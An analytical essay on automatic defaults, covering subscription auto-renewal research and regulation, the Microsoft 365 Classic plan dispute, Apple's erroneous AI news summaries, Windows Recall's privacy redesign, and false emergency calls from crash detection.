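Many people want their subscriptions to continue without thinking about them. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that negative options can lower transaction costs and keep a service uninterrupted.

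Insurance is the best example. Suppose a household forgets to renew its home insurance and, before anyone notices, runs a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys €200,000 of property. Renewing the policy automatically is worth €200 on average. If an unwanted renewal costs €50 after a refund, the action threshold is 50/250, or 0.2, so the insurer should renew even for customers who probably want to leave, as long as the chance that they want to stay is above 20%.

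The same calculation gives a very different result for a newspaper subscription. A reader can restart a lapsed subscription in a minute, which might be worth €1, while an unwanted month might cost €35. The threshold is then 35/36, or 0.97. These figures are made up, but the results differ because a lapsed newspaper subscription is easy to restart, whereas nobody can insure a house that has already burnt down.

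### Replaced cards as moments of choice

A bank statement doesn't show whether a subscriber is contented or has forgotten the subscription. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to tell the two apart. When a card expires or goes missing, the seller usually can't charge the new one until the customer enters its details, so a subscription that would normally renew by default ends that month if the customer does nothing.

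The researchers used records from a large US card network, covering August 2017 to December 2021, to study ten big monthly subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. They had agreed not to name the services. They followed customers whose cards were replaced exactly 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. After leaving out the first month, which often looked like a trial, they had 635,021 subscriptions.

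About 2 percent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. Purchases of groceries and petrol on the account soon returned to normal, so people had not just moved their spending to another card.

To turn this into an estimate of revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled how much a subscriber values the service above its price. Calling that value *v*,

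*v*ₜ = *ρ* × *v*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *ρ* is how much of last month's value carries over and *ε* is a random change. A customer who is paying attention cancels once *v* falls below zero. In most months this happens only with probability *λ*, but in the month of a card replacement everyone pays attention. They then chose the values that best reproduced the observed cancellations.

The average *λ* was 0.18, so someone who loses interest for good makes an average of (1 − *λ*)/*λ*, or about 4.6, further payments before cancelling. *λ* varied widely between services.

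| | Chance of paying attention in a month | Months subscribed with full attention | Months subscribed as estimated | Revenue compared with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service G | 50% | 20.4 | 23.8 | 1.14 times |
| Service B | 18% | 3.9 | 14.2 | 3.30 times |
| Service I | 4.5% | 3.9 | 54.7 | 2.16 times |
| Average of all ten | 18% | 13.2 | 34.0 | 1.87 times |

The months in the table cover only customers who would eventually cancel if they paid attention. About a quarter of service I's customers would never have cancelled, so its revenue rises less than one would expect from the months alone.

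In a second model, where people pay full attention but find cancelling a nuisance, the average increase in revenue is 120 percent instead of 87 percent. Einav and colleagues can't tell from the card data which model is right, but they think inattention is probably the larger cause. They cite a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The effect on revenue was also 75 percent larger for customers who had used their card to borrow cash, which the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

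Both models assume that a customer who leaves never returns, but about a fifth of those who stopped for two months or more came back during the study. Some lapses were therefore probably accidents, and the revenue estimates may be somewhat too high. A bigger limitation is that the data include only people who signed up, so they omit anyone who saw the words "renews automatically" and closed the page.

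### Readers who stayed away

In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) studied people who had not yet subscribed to a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, new readers who reached its paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. The trial either renewed automatically or ended by itself, lasted two or four weeks, and was free or cost €0.99. The researchers dropped one of the eight combinations because a technical error had let its readers skip entering their payment details, which left 1,389,869 readers.

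After the trial, all readers faced the same prices, which reached €34.99 a month after a two-month discount. To cancel, they had to contact the newspaper by phone, web page, email or letter. Readers whose trial ended automatically got an email with a link for renewing in one click. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020 and counted every kind of plan, in case people turned down the trial but subscribed another way.

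| Period | Effect of offering a trial that renewed automatically |
|---|---|
| During the trial | 35% fewer readers subscribed |
| First months afterwards | Subscribed days were 20 to 38% higher |
| All 20 months afterwards | 7% fewer readers subscribed at any point |
| Trial and afterwards together | 23% fewer readers subscribed at any point |

About a third of the potential subscribers stayed away from the trial that renewed itself. If readers had overlooked the renewal, or felt sure they would cancel in time, equal numbers would have taken both kinds of trial. The percentages describe a small group, since only 3,844 readers subscribed during the trial period.

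Many people who stayed subscribed after an automatic renewal hardly used what they were paying for. Among people on the two-week €0.99 trial, 49 percent of the 85 who were still subscribed after automatic renewal visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 91 percent of the 75 who were subscribed after a trial that ended automatically.

Miller and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of people are inert, and that an inert person who wants to cancel has an 85 percent chance each month of failing to do so. The card study used a very different method and arrived at a similar average, 82 percent. Miller and colleagues also estimate that only 8 percent of inert people don't realise they are inert.

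An inert reader who expects to have trouble cancelling has good reason to refuse even a free trial. Suppose they get one chance to cancel before the trial ends and another each month after that. If they have an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel each time, they can expect to make about four full-price payments, or roughly €140, on top of the discounted months.

That 8 percent is somewhat uncertain. Readers may have turned down automatic renewal because it annoyed them, not because they predicted their own behaviour. The researchers allow for this with a penalty they call "spite", estimated at only about 3 cents a month. But their main model also assumes that people foresee their inertia either perfectly or not at all. An alternative model in the appendix lets people partly underestimate how hard it will be to cancel, and estimates that 77 percent do, with a 95 percent confidence interval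 of 13 to 80 percent. The finding that automatic renewal deters people is much firmer than any estimate of how well they foresee their inertia, because it comes directly from the random assignment.

A company that looked only at its trial customers would have missed all this. Among people who took the trial, automatic renewal produced about 13 times as many paying subscribers. Acceptance rates in product logs are misleading for the same reason, which is that they leave people out, but here the people left out are those who never became customers.

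Einav's team did not measure what a seller gains by choosing automatic renewal. At the newspaper, automatic renewal raised revenue by about 2.5 cents for each reader who saw the offer, compared with average revenue of 29 cents. By month 16, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

### Why the seller's sums come out differently

Horvitz's rule counts what an action is worth to the user. A seller who counts its own revenue will set a different threshold. Suppose that a renewal earns the seller *m*, that a share *p* of customers want it, and that a share *r* of those would remember to renew if the seller asked. With automatic renewal, and if nobody cancels in time, the seller earns *m* per customer. If it asks first, it earns *prm*. Its gain from not asking is therefore

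*m* × (1 − *pr*)

If *r* is 0.9 and 90 percent of customers want the renewal, the seller gains 19 percent of the price per customer by not asking. If only 30 percent want it, the seller gains 73 percent. The seller's gain from not asking grows as fewer customers want the renewal, whereas under Horvitz's rule a low *p* is a reason not to renew.

The newspaper's figures give a rough estimate of *p*. Of the 475 people who took the two-week €0.99 trial that ended automatically, 75, or 16 percent, were subscribed afterwards. Of the 182 whose trial renewed automatically, 85, or 47 percent, stayed subscribed. Renewing for everybody would have benefited readers overall only if each of the 16 percent gained more than five times what each of the others lost. That seems unlikely, because a reader could renew with one click.

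The seller can often tell who has lost interest. In the group whose trial ended automatically, about 210 people did not visit the site in the next two weeks, and only about 7 of them had a subscription. A newspaper could stop charging readers who never visit. Email companies have to guess what a user wants from indirect signs, but a subscription business may have good evidence and a financial reason to ignore it.

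Poor design may therefore be deliberate. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models a seller that chooses the length of a free trial mainly to influence how closely customers pay attention. At the newspaper, four-week trials did lead to somewhat more subscribing later. But the same thing happened with trials that ended automatically, so forgetting to cancel can't be the whole explanation.

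Sellers who exploit customers' inertia lose sign-ups. Measuring that loss took a randomised experiment and 20 months of records, whereas the extra revenue arrives with the next payment.

### Microsoft 365 and the plan behind the cancel button

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia and raised the price. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers with automatic renewal would pay the new price from their next renewal.

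They could also have kept their old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. Microsoft called this plan Classic but did not mention it in the two emails or the blog post that announced the change. To find it, a subscriber had to go to their account, choose "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to the Federal Court for allegedly misleading roughly 2.7 million customers. In its announcement, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid its cheaper Classic plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones. Customers helped uncover the practice by reporting that the Classic plans had appeared when they tried to cancel.

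The ACCC gives the example of someone whose Personal plan was due to renew on 19 April 2025. An email on 9 January told them about Copilot and the new price. A second, on 13 April, said that Microsoft would charge A$159 unless they cancelled at least two days before the renewal, which left them four days. The emails gave the date and amount of the charge while there was still time to stop it, but this didn't help much because the customer could not see the alternative.

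An extra A$40 to A$50 a year from 2.7 million customers comes to more than A$100 million. This total indicates how much money depended on the default, but it is not an estimate of the harm, because some of those customers presumably wanted Copilot. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit to the company or, if nobody can work out the benefit, 30 percent of its adjusted turnover during the breach. Tying the penalty to the benefit is sensible, because a fixed fine could be smaller than the profit.

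Microsoft (2025) apologised on 6 November, ten days after the regulator filed its case. It emailed subscribers about Classic and offered to refund the price difference, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Only people who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025 could get the refund, so those who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan without one.

The remedy thus relied on the same default as the original price rise. If customers were as slow to act as the newspaper's readers, with a 15 percent chance of acting in any month, only about 28 percent of those who wanted to switch would have done so within two months. An email about a refund should prompt more of them to switch, though probably not all. The offer also had problems almost immediately, according to CX Today's *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action*.

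*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes the defence Microsoft has since filed. The company accepts that the emails and the blog post did not mention Classic, but argues that adding Copilot did not need separate consent because delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". It also describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary plan without new AI features for people who were about to leave. It points out that the emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that a support article and a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

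The retention argument has some force, since shops don't normally advertise the discounts they offer customers who are leaving. But Classic was essentially the plan these customers already had, at the price they already paid, and calling it a special offer doesn't change that. Maddocks also expects Microsoft to struggle to persuade the court. The firm adds that because Classic was temporary, it might affect the remedy more than liability.

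The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its article on 20 July 2026. Later that month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether Microsoft had misled Microsoft 365 customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate Consumer NZ's complaint about the same practice.

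### Subscription law in the United States and Britain

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining it. The rule would have covered negative options in all media and set requirements for disclosure, consent and cancellation, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in July 2025. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026) explains that the court did so because the FTC had not carried out a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects. The ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. Under these plans, a seller announces a shipment,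 such as a book club's monthly choice, and sends it unless the customer refuses.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a notice that contains no draft rule. In it, the agency asks, among other things, whether a new rule is needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) reports that comments were due by 13 April. The agency also wanted data on "saves", the offers sellers make to people trying to cancel, including how many people accept them and whether they make cancelling harder. Microsoft's Classic page would presumably count as a save.

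The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) still requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly before they take payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC used this law against Amazon, which it accused of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, two months after a court struck down the click-to-cancel rule, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Some customers who had barely used Prime were to get their refund automatically.

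New York City also has its own click-to-cancel rule, which requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start. It took effect on 1 October 2026, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

The subscription rules in Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 would go further. They would require businesses to send reminders before payments, provide an easy way to cancel, and offer cooling-off periods both at the start and after certain renewals, such as when a free trial becomes a paid plan. The government planned to introduce these rules in spring 2026 but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

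### Reminders, easy cancellation, refunds and confirmation

Making cancellation easy helps people who want to leave but find the process a nuisance, not people who have forgotten they subscribed. If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention is the larger cause, click-to-cancel rules address the smaller part of the problem, though they are still worthwhile because they cost honest sellers very little.

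A reminder reaches people who have forgotten, if they read it. Requiring confirmation to renew goes further, because the subscription ends unless the customer says yes. To compare the remedies, we can consider a customer who loses interest just after a reminder or confirmation and otherwise has the average 18 percent chance of noticing in any month. We also assume that a reminder prompts half of such customers to cancel.

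| Remedy | Unwanted payments on average |
|---|---|
| None, or easier cancellation for someone who has forgotten | 4.6 |
| A reminder every six months | 3.7 |
| Confirmation every six months | 2.9 |

The assumption about reminders is a guess, and Microsoft's emails show that a reminder's effect depends heavily on what it contains. The estimate for confirmation has better support. In the models of Einav and colleagues, requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew removes 45 percent of the extra revenue if people fail to cancel because of inattention, and 48 percent if they fail to because cancelling is a nuisance. Both figures assume that prices and sign-ups stay the same.

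Requiring confirmation also has a drawback, because some people who want the service will forget to confirm. This hardly matters for a newspaper, but it could be ruinous for home insurance. Einav and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only when an account has been inactive for some time, which would spare regular users the question. This would suit newspapers and streaming services, but not insurance or data backup, which people want to keep even though they may go years without using them. Those services should renew automatically, with clear reminders and a refund for anyone who had meant to leave.

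A refund can reverse an unwanted charge almost exactly, which most remedies for unwanted actions cannot do. But if customers must claim refunds, they first have to notice the renewal they overlooked. Automatic refunds avoid this problem and also change the seller's incentive. If the seller has to return every unwanted payment, its gain from not asking falls from *m*(1 − *pr*) to *pm*(1 − *r*). That gain comes only from customers who want the service but would have forgotten to renew it, and it grows when more people want the renewal.

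## Notification summaries and Windows Recall

In 2024, Apple launched notification summaries, which rewrite iPhone alerts, including those from news apps, and Microsoft announced Recall, which saves pictures of a Windows PC's screen. A mistake by either feature can harm people who never used it. Apple later withdrew the summaries for news apps, and Microsoft withdrew Recall altogether for most of a year.

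### How three alerts became one line

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Since iOS 18.1, released in October 2024, it has included summaries of notifications, which Apple recommends for catching up with a busy group chat. With news, the feature worked as follows:

1. The phone gathered several alerts from the same app into a stack.
2. A language model on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters, cut the alerts down to a few words each.
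3. The phone joined the phrases with semicolons and showed them as a single notification under the publisher's name. As 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains, this appeared on top of the stack, and the user had to tap it to see the original alerts.

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in Britain, one of its notification summaries appeared under the name of BBC News and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple. It also reported that a November summary under the name of the *New York Times* had read "Netanyahu arrested", though it could not verify the screenshot. The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal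 Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of 'misleading' headlines* reports that other summaries announced that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet started.

The Netanyahu error is easy to understand, because dropping one word turns an arrest warrant into an arrest. The Mangione error is harder to explain because, according to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*, it was unclear what the BBC's original headline was. Reece (2024), who liked the summaries enough to keep them on, thought they went wrong mainly when they reduced several notifications to a few words each.

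Apple knew months before the launch that summaries could mislead, having written that they occasionally remove important nuance (Apple, 2024). It trained the model on summaries written by larger models, keeping only the good ones, and had people grade 750 summaries for each use, such as email or notifications. A sample of that size is enough to compare two models but too small to reliably catch rare, serious errors. If one summary in a thousand invents a death or an arrest, a sample of 750 has a 47 percent chance of containing no such error (0.999⁷⁵⁰). If ten million phones each showed ten summaries a day, the same rate would produce 100,000 such errors daily.

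### Whether users had turned the summaries on

The people who saw the false BBC headline had turned on Apple Intelligence, which was opt-in in iOS 18.1 and 18.2, according to 9to5Mac. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* says that iOS 18.2 also showed a set-up screen for notification summaries. But Apple Intelligence was a bundle of features, including writing tools and image generation, and some of them started automatically. For example, Apple says that summaries of text messages appear once someone turns on Apple Intelligence. Turning it on is therefore weak evidence that a person wanted software to rewrite their news.

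In January 2025, Apple released iOS 18.3, which switched on the whole Apple Intelligence bundle automatically for people who installed the update. Users could opt out, but many had never asked for the features. The same update withdrew the news summaries, which had drawn the most complaints.

### Why a reader could not spot the false headline

As with Excel's converted gene names, nothing distinguished the error from the correct entries around it. The false phrase had the same style as the two true ones and the same publisher's name above it. A small icon showed that the line was a summary, but accurate summaries had the icon too. If every summary carries a label, then

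P(wrong | label) = P(wrong)

so the label can't help a reader decide which summary to doubt. It does tell them that software wrote the line, which may make them more careful in general.

Readers could check a summary only by opening the stack and reading the original alerts. Anyone who did this every time would read more than they would without the feature. People probably check only the summaries that surprise them. A reader might well have checked the claim about Mangione, but "Netanyahu arrested" was believable on the day the court issued its warrant.

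Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, argues that a headline is already a summary, and that Apple could have saved space by showing three truncated headlines. This is a good objection because readers can see that a truncated headline is incomplete and know to tap for the rest, whereas a false summary looks complete. It also reduces the benefit Apple can claim, since the summary has to be compared with three truncated headlines rather than with nothing.

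### Suspension, new labels and the return to news apps

Apple did not answer the BBC until January 2025. It then said that the summaries were optional, that it was improving them using user feedback, and that an update would make clearer when its AI had written the text, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports. Publishers objected that a clearer label would leave the false headlines in place. After another error, in a summary of a *Washington Post* story, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, saying only that it was "working on improvements". It kept them for other apps, displayed in italics, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

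Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. Neither automated summaries nor human editors can meet that standard, but even a small risk of a false headline is hard to justify when a shortened headline would be nearly as useful.

News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and for everyone that September. Users can choose which categories of app to summarise, and AppleInsider notes that only news and entertainment has a warning, in red text: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary is in italics and labelled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Reports differ on whether news summaries are on by default. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a screen on which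 users opt in or out of each category, while iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says news summaries come on automatically with Apple Intelligence. These could both be true if the screen appears with the categories already selected.

Apple says it improved the summaries but has not explained how. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, a journalist writes that he used to notice about one wrong summary a week but could not recall any since the feature came back. He also found no reports of new false headlines, although more people now owned phones that could produce them. These observations are mildly encouraging, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed.

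Tests of the underlying model are less reassuring. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested Apple's model on 900 short texts that left open which of two people something applied to. The summary invented an answer in 15 percent of cases, and 72 percent of those answers followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size invented an answer in only 6 percent of cases, so Apple could probably have done better even on a phone. AppleInsider points out that the researchers made the texts ambiguous on purpose and used Apple's developer tools, so these rates don't apply to everyday notifications.

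AI can summarise news well under easier conditions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked 41,331 summaries that three browsers produced from 13,777 articles and found them broadly accurate, though another AI model did most of the checking. The browsers had the full article and room for several sentences, while the iPhone had only the text of the alerts and had to fit three of them on one line.

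### A searchable history of the screen

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers built to run AI models locally. Recall saves a picture of the screen every five seconds, according to SecurityWeek. AI software on the PC lets users search the pictures by describing what they want to find. Microsoft (2025) suggests using it to find a lost document, a web page the user forgot to bookmark, or a figure that a colleague shared in some app.

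Recall was to be on by default, with most of its history stored unencrypted, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss. Security researchers objected to both choices. The history could include passwords, bank details and private messages, and an intruder who got into the PC could read it. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* adds that Recall had saved pictures of credit card and social security numbers. An intruder could therefore find much of what the owner had merely looked at, as well as what they had chosen to keep.

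Microsoft had one good argument for recording by default, which is that Recall can't find anything from before the user switched it on. Switching it on after losing a web page is too late. Home insurance also has to be in place before a loss, which justifies renewing it automatically. But losing a web page matters much less, since most people can find it again in a few minutes. The harm from an unwanted recording can be large and hard to undo, because deleting the history doesn't delete a copy that was already stolen.

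### From on by default to off by default

Microsoft changed its plan for Recall before the feature reached customers. In June 2024, it promised in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* to encrypt the search index and to decrypt screenshots only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. The company attributed the changes to its principles of making products secure by design and by default. GeekWire reports that the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale that month without Recall.

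In September Microsoft described a more thorough redesign. David Weston, its head of Windows security, confirmed that Recall would not take pictures unless the user turned it on, and that users could remove it from the PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft describes Recall's new security features, says the feature is opt-in*. Microsoft also added a filter meant to keep passwords and card numbers out of the history. Microsoft missed the October release date, gave volunteers a test version in November, and made Recall generally available in April 2025. It says that the pictures never leave the PC and that neither Microsoft nor an employer's IT staff can see them.

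Making Recall opt-in raised *p* in Horvitz's rule, because nearly everyone who turns Recall on wants it. People who would like an opt-in feature often never discover it, but Microsoft largely avoided this problem by asking each owner once, during set-up, and leaving Recall off unless they said yes.

The two companies' remedies dealt with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it changed | Effect on the underlying error |
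|---|---|---|
| Apple suspended news summaries | Which alerts the phone rewrites | Prevented false news headlines for about eight months |
| Apple added italics, a label and a warning | What readers know about who wrote the line | None |
| Microsoft made Recall opt-in | How many PCs keep a history | None on a PC where Recall is on |
| Microsoft added encryption and a sign-in check | Who can read the history | None, but a stolen history is harder to read |
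| Microsoft added a filter | What Recall saves | Fewer secrets saved, as long as the filter recognises them |

Microsoft's remedies were stronger because they protect people who pay no attention. Recall records nothing if the owner skips the question, and its history is still encrypted if the owner forgets it is running. Apple's labels help only readers who notice them and then check. The labels were still worth adding, if only because they help readers blame Apple instead of the BBC for a false summary.

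### Recall in 2026

The argument about Recall's security continued after the feature became opt-in. In March 2026 a researcher reported another way to access the history on a PC where Recall was in use, and Weston replied that this was "not a bypass" of its protections, according to Voss's timeline. An opt-in setting limits how many people such a weakness can affect, but it does not protect those who turned Recall on because they trusted the redesign.

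It did not make Recall popular either. Windows Central's *You won* reported early in 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking Recall as part of a wider retreat from AI features in Windows. DocuPoint's summary of that report, *Microsoft Internally Considers Recall a Failure, Explores Rework* (2026), says people inside the company thought Recall had failed in its current form and were considering a new name. The report relies on unnamed sources. Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) quotes a September Windows Central article saying that the launch had tarnished the whole Copilot+ brand. If so, a default setting that no customer ever received damaged the brand.

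*Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that by October Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that saves and searches only what the user selects. This goes further than making Recall opt-in. Turning Recall on is a single decision that covers thousands of later pictures, while a Pantheon user decides about each item, so the software no longer acts unprompted. But Pantheon can't find things the user didn't think to save, which was the point of Recall. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports hostile reactions even to a more restrained alternative called Context Vault.

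### Harm to people who never chose the feature

Horvitz's rule includes only an action's value to the user, so it leaves out harm to the BBC, Mangione and Nadal. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a correct summary saves the reader three seconds and a false one wastes a minute. The phone should then summarise if the probability of being right is at least 60/63, which allows up to one false summary in 21. Now suppose that a false summary also does ten minutes' worth of harm to the publisher and the person it describes. The threshold rises to 660/663, which allows only one false summary in 221. A company that measures user satisfaction will tend to accept the first error rate.

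The suspension in January 2025 protected publishers, but the phone still summarised ordinary messages. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a test in which a text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and said that one had tested positive without specifying which. Apple's model attributed the result to the gay client. In a real message, neither the client nor the sender would see that summary, so neither could correct it. When Gmail's Smart Compose suggested the wrong pronoun, the writer could at least delete it before anyone else read it.

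Recall raises a similar problem even when it makes no mistakes. The PC's owner agrees to the recording, but the people whose emails, photos and messages appear on the screen do not. If one person in ten turned Recall on, a message sent to eight people would have a 57 percent chance of reaching at least one Recall user (1 − 0.9⁸), assuming they all read it on a PC that can run Recall. Making the feature opt-in reduces this risk but gives the sender no say in whether the message is recorded.

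Apps can give senders some protection. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, which keeps its messages out of Recall. Apple could similarly let a publisher or message sender mark text that the phone should show exactly as written. Reading the full text would take a few seconds longer, but its author would decide whether the phone could summarize it.

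## Automatic emergency calls from phones and watches

If software always did nothing in uncertain cases, fewer people would have encountered Clippy's offers to help write letters, damaged gene lists or false headlines. But doing nothing would be dangerous after a phone registers a violent jolt, because its owner may be unconscious. Apple and Google therefore sell phones and watches that respond to such a jolt by calling emergency services unless the owner stops them.

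### How a phone infers a crash

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022 with the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. It uses motion sensors, GPS, a barometer and a microphone, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). No single reading is enough, so the software combines the change in speed with the force of the impact, the change in air pressure and the noise, according to Apple's executives in MacRumors' *Apple Executives Offer Closer Look at iPhone 14's Crash Detection* (2022). The car's speed beforehand affects what other evidence the software needs.

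Apple and Google both deliberately exclude minor collisions. An Apple executive's minor rear-end collision in New York did not set off Crash Detection. Google tuned its Pixel phones to detect severe crashes, which its engineers found were more common at relative speeds of 25 miles per hour or more.

The software also needs signs that the owner was driving. iphonewalle's *Apple Responds to Video Testing Crash Detection Feature With Junkyard Vehicles* (2022) describes a junkyard test in which iPhones in stationary cars did not detect the collision. Apple replied that the phones had no Bluetooth link to the car, and that the cars might not have travelled far enough beforehand. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) explains that skiing can cause false alarms because a chairlift ride can register as driving, and a sudden stop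 at the bottom of the slope then resembles a crash.

Apple added Fall Detection to its watches in 2018. The feature detects falls from the path of the wrist and the acceleration at impact. Apple says that if the wearer moves after a fall, the watch shows an alert but does not call automatically. Google's Pixel Watch 3 has a related feature, Loss of Pulse Detection, which shines light into the skin to check for a pulse.

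The makers' own pages give these waiting times:

| Feature | Before the countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Crash Detection | 10-second alert | 30 seconds |
| Apple Fall Detection | About a minute without movement | 30 seconds |
| Google car crash detection | – | 60 seconds |
| Google Loss of Pulse Detection | Check-in of about 15 seconds | About 20 seconds |

When an iPhone detects a crash, it starts a countdown and sounds a whooping alarm, vibrates and flashes its lights. If nobody responds, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message that gives its location.

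Apple turns on Crash Detection by default for everyone, but Fall Detection only for people who have given their age as 55 or over. This makes sense because older people are more likely to need Fall Detection.

### What silence means during the countdown

The countdown gives the user a chance to cancel the call before it is placed, and it treats no answer as approval. Although silence is poor evidence that a subscriber wants another month of a newspaper, it can be good evidence of an accident, because an unconscious person can't answer and an uninjured one usually can.

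An unanswered alarm is stronger evidence of an accident when uninjured people rarely miss the alarm. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports a trial in which users cleared 15 of 16 check-ins. Suppose 2 percent of alarms follow an accident that has left the owner unable to respond, and uninjured people miss one alarm in 16. A lack of response then raises the probability of a real accident from 2 percent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98/16), or about 25 percent. If 80 percent of uninjured people miss the alarm, the probability rises only to 2.5 percent.

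Skiers are probably closer to the second case. Many don't hear or feel the alarm through their helmets and thick clothing, according to The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023), so the countdown is of little use to them.

### False calls from roller coasters and ski slopes

The first reports of false calls came within weeks of the launch. *WCPO* (2022) describes calls from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster at Kings Island, an amusement park in Ohio. More false calls followed when the ski season began.

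| Dispatch centre | Automated calls |
|---|---|
| Warren County, Ohio (Kings Island) | 12 from 18 September to 9 October 2022 |
| Summit County, Colorado | 71 in one December weekend, 185 from 13 to 22 January |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | 15 to 20 a day |
| Vail, Colorado | About 20 a day |
| Grand County, Colorado | 20 to 30 a day |

The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December onwards, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

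None of the 71 automatic calls Summit County received over a December weekend was an emergency, but dispatchers had to check each one. They called the phone back, and if nobody answered, a deputy tried to locate the skier through the ski patrol. On one Sunday morning, 11 of the dispatch centre's 30 calls came from crash detection. Dispatchers often had to put other callers on hold, including some with real emergencies.

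The burden on emergency services varied widely by place. New Zealand's fire service counted only six alerts after November 2022, five of them false, and the police told Newstalk ZB that the alerts were not creating a demand problem. Even in Vail, some calls were real, including two that came from iPhones at the same moment because both owners had been in a car crash.

Apple released "Crash Detection optimizations" in iOS 16.1.2 in November 2022 (MacRumors, 2022) and made further changes in iOS 16.3.1 (iMore, *iPhone 14's hapless Crash Detection feature tweaked in new iOS update*). Apple also sent four people to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day. In February 2023, it was still unclear whether the updates had reduced false calls, according to MacRumors. That April, Apple began telling people who had called by accident to stay on the line and explain, which saves dispatchers from having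 to call back (MacRumors, *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators*, 2023).

Apple has also lengthened the undo window, giving people 40 seconds to respond to a crash alert instead of the original 20. The extra time delays help for people who are really hurt. In cardiac arrest, each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10 percent, according to Shah and Sunshine, so a 20-second delay would lower it by about 3 percent. Most crash injuries are probably less sensitive to a few seconds, so the longer window seems a reasonable tradeoff.

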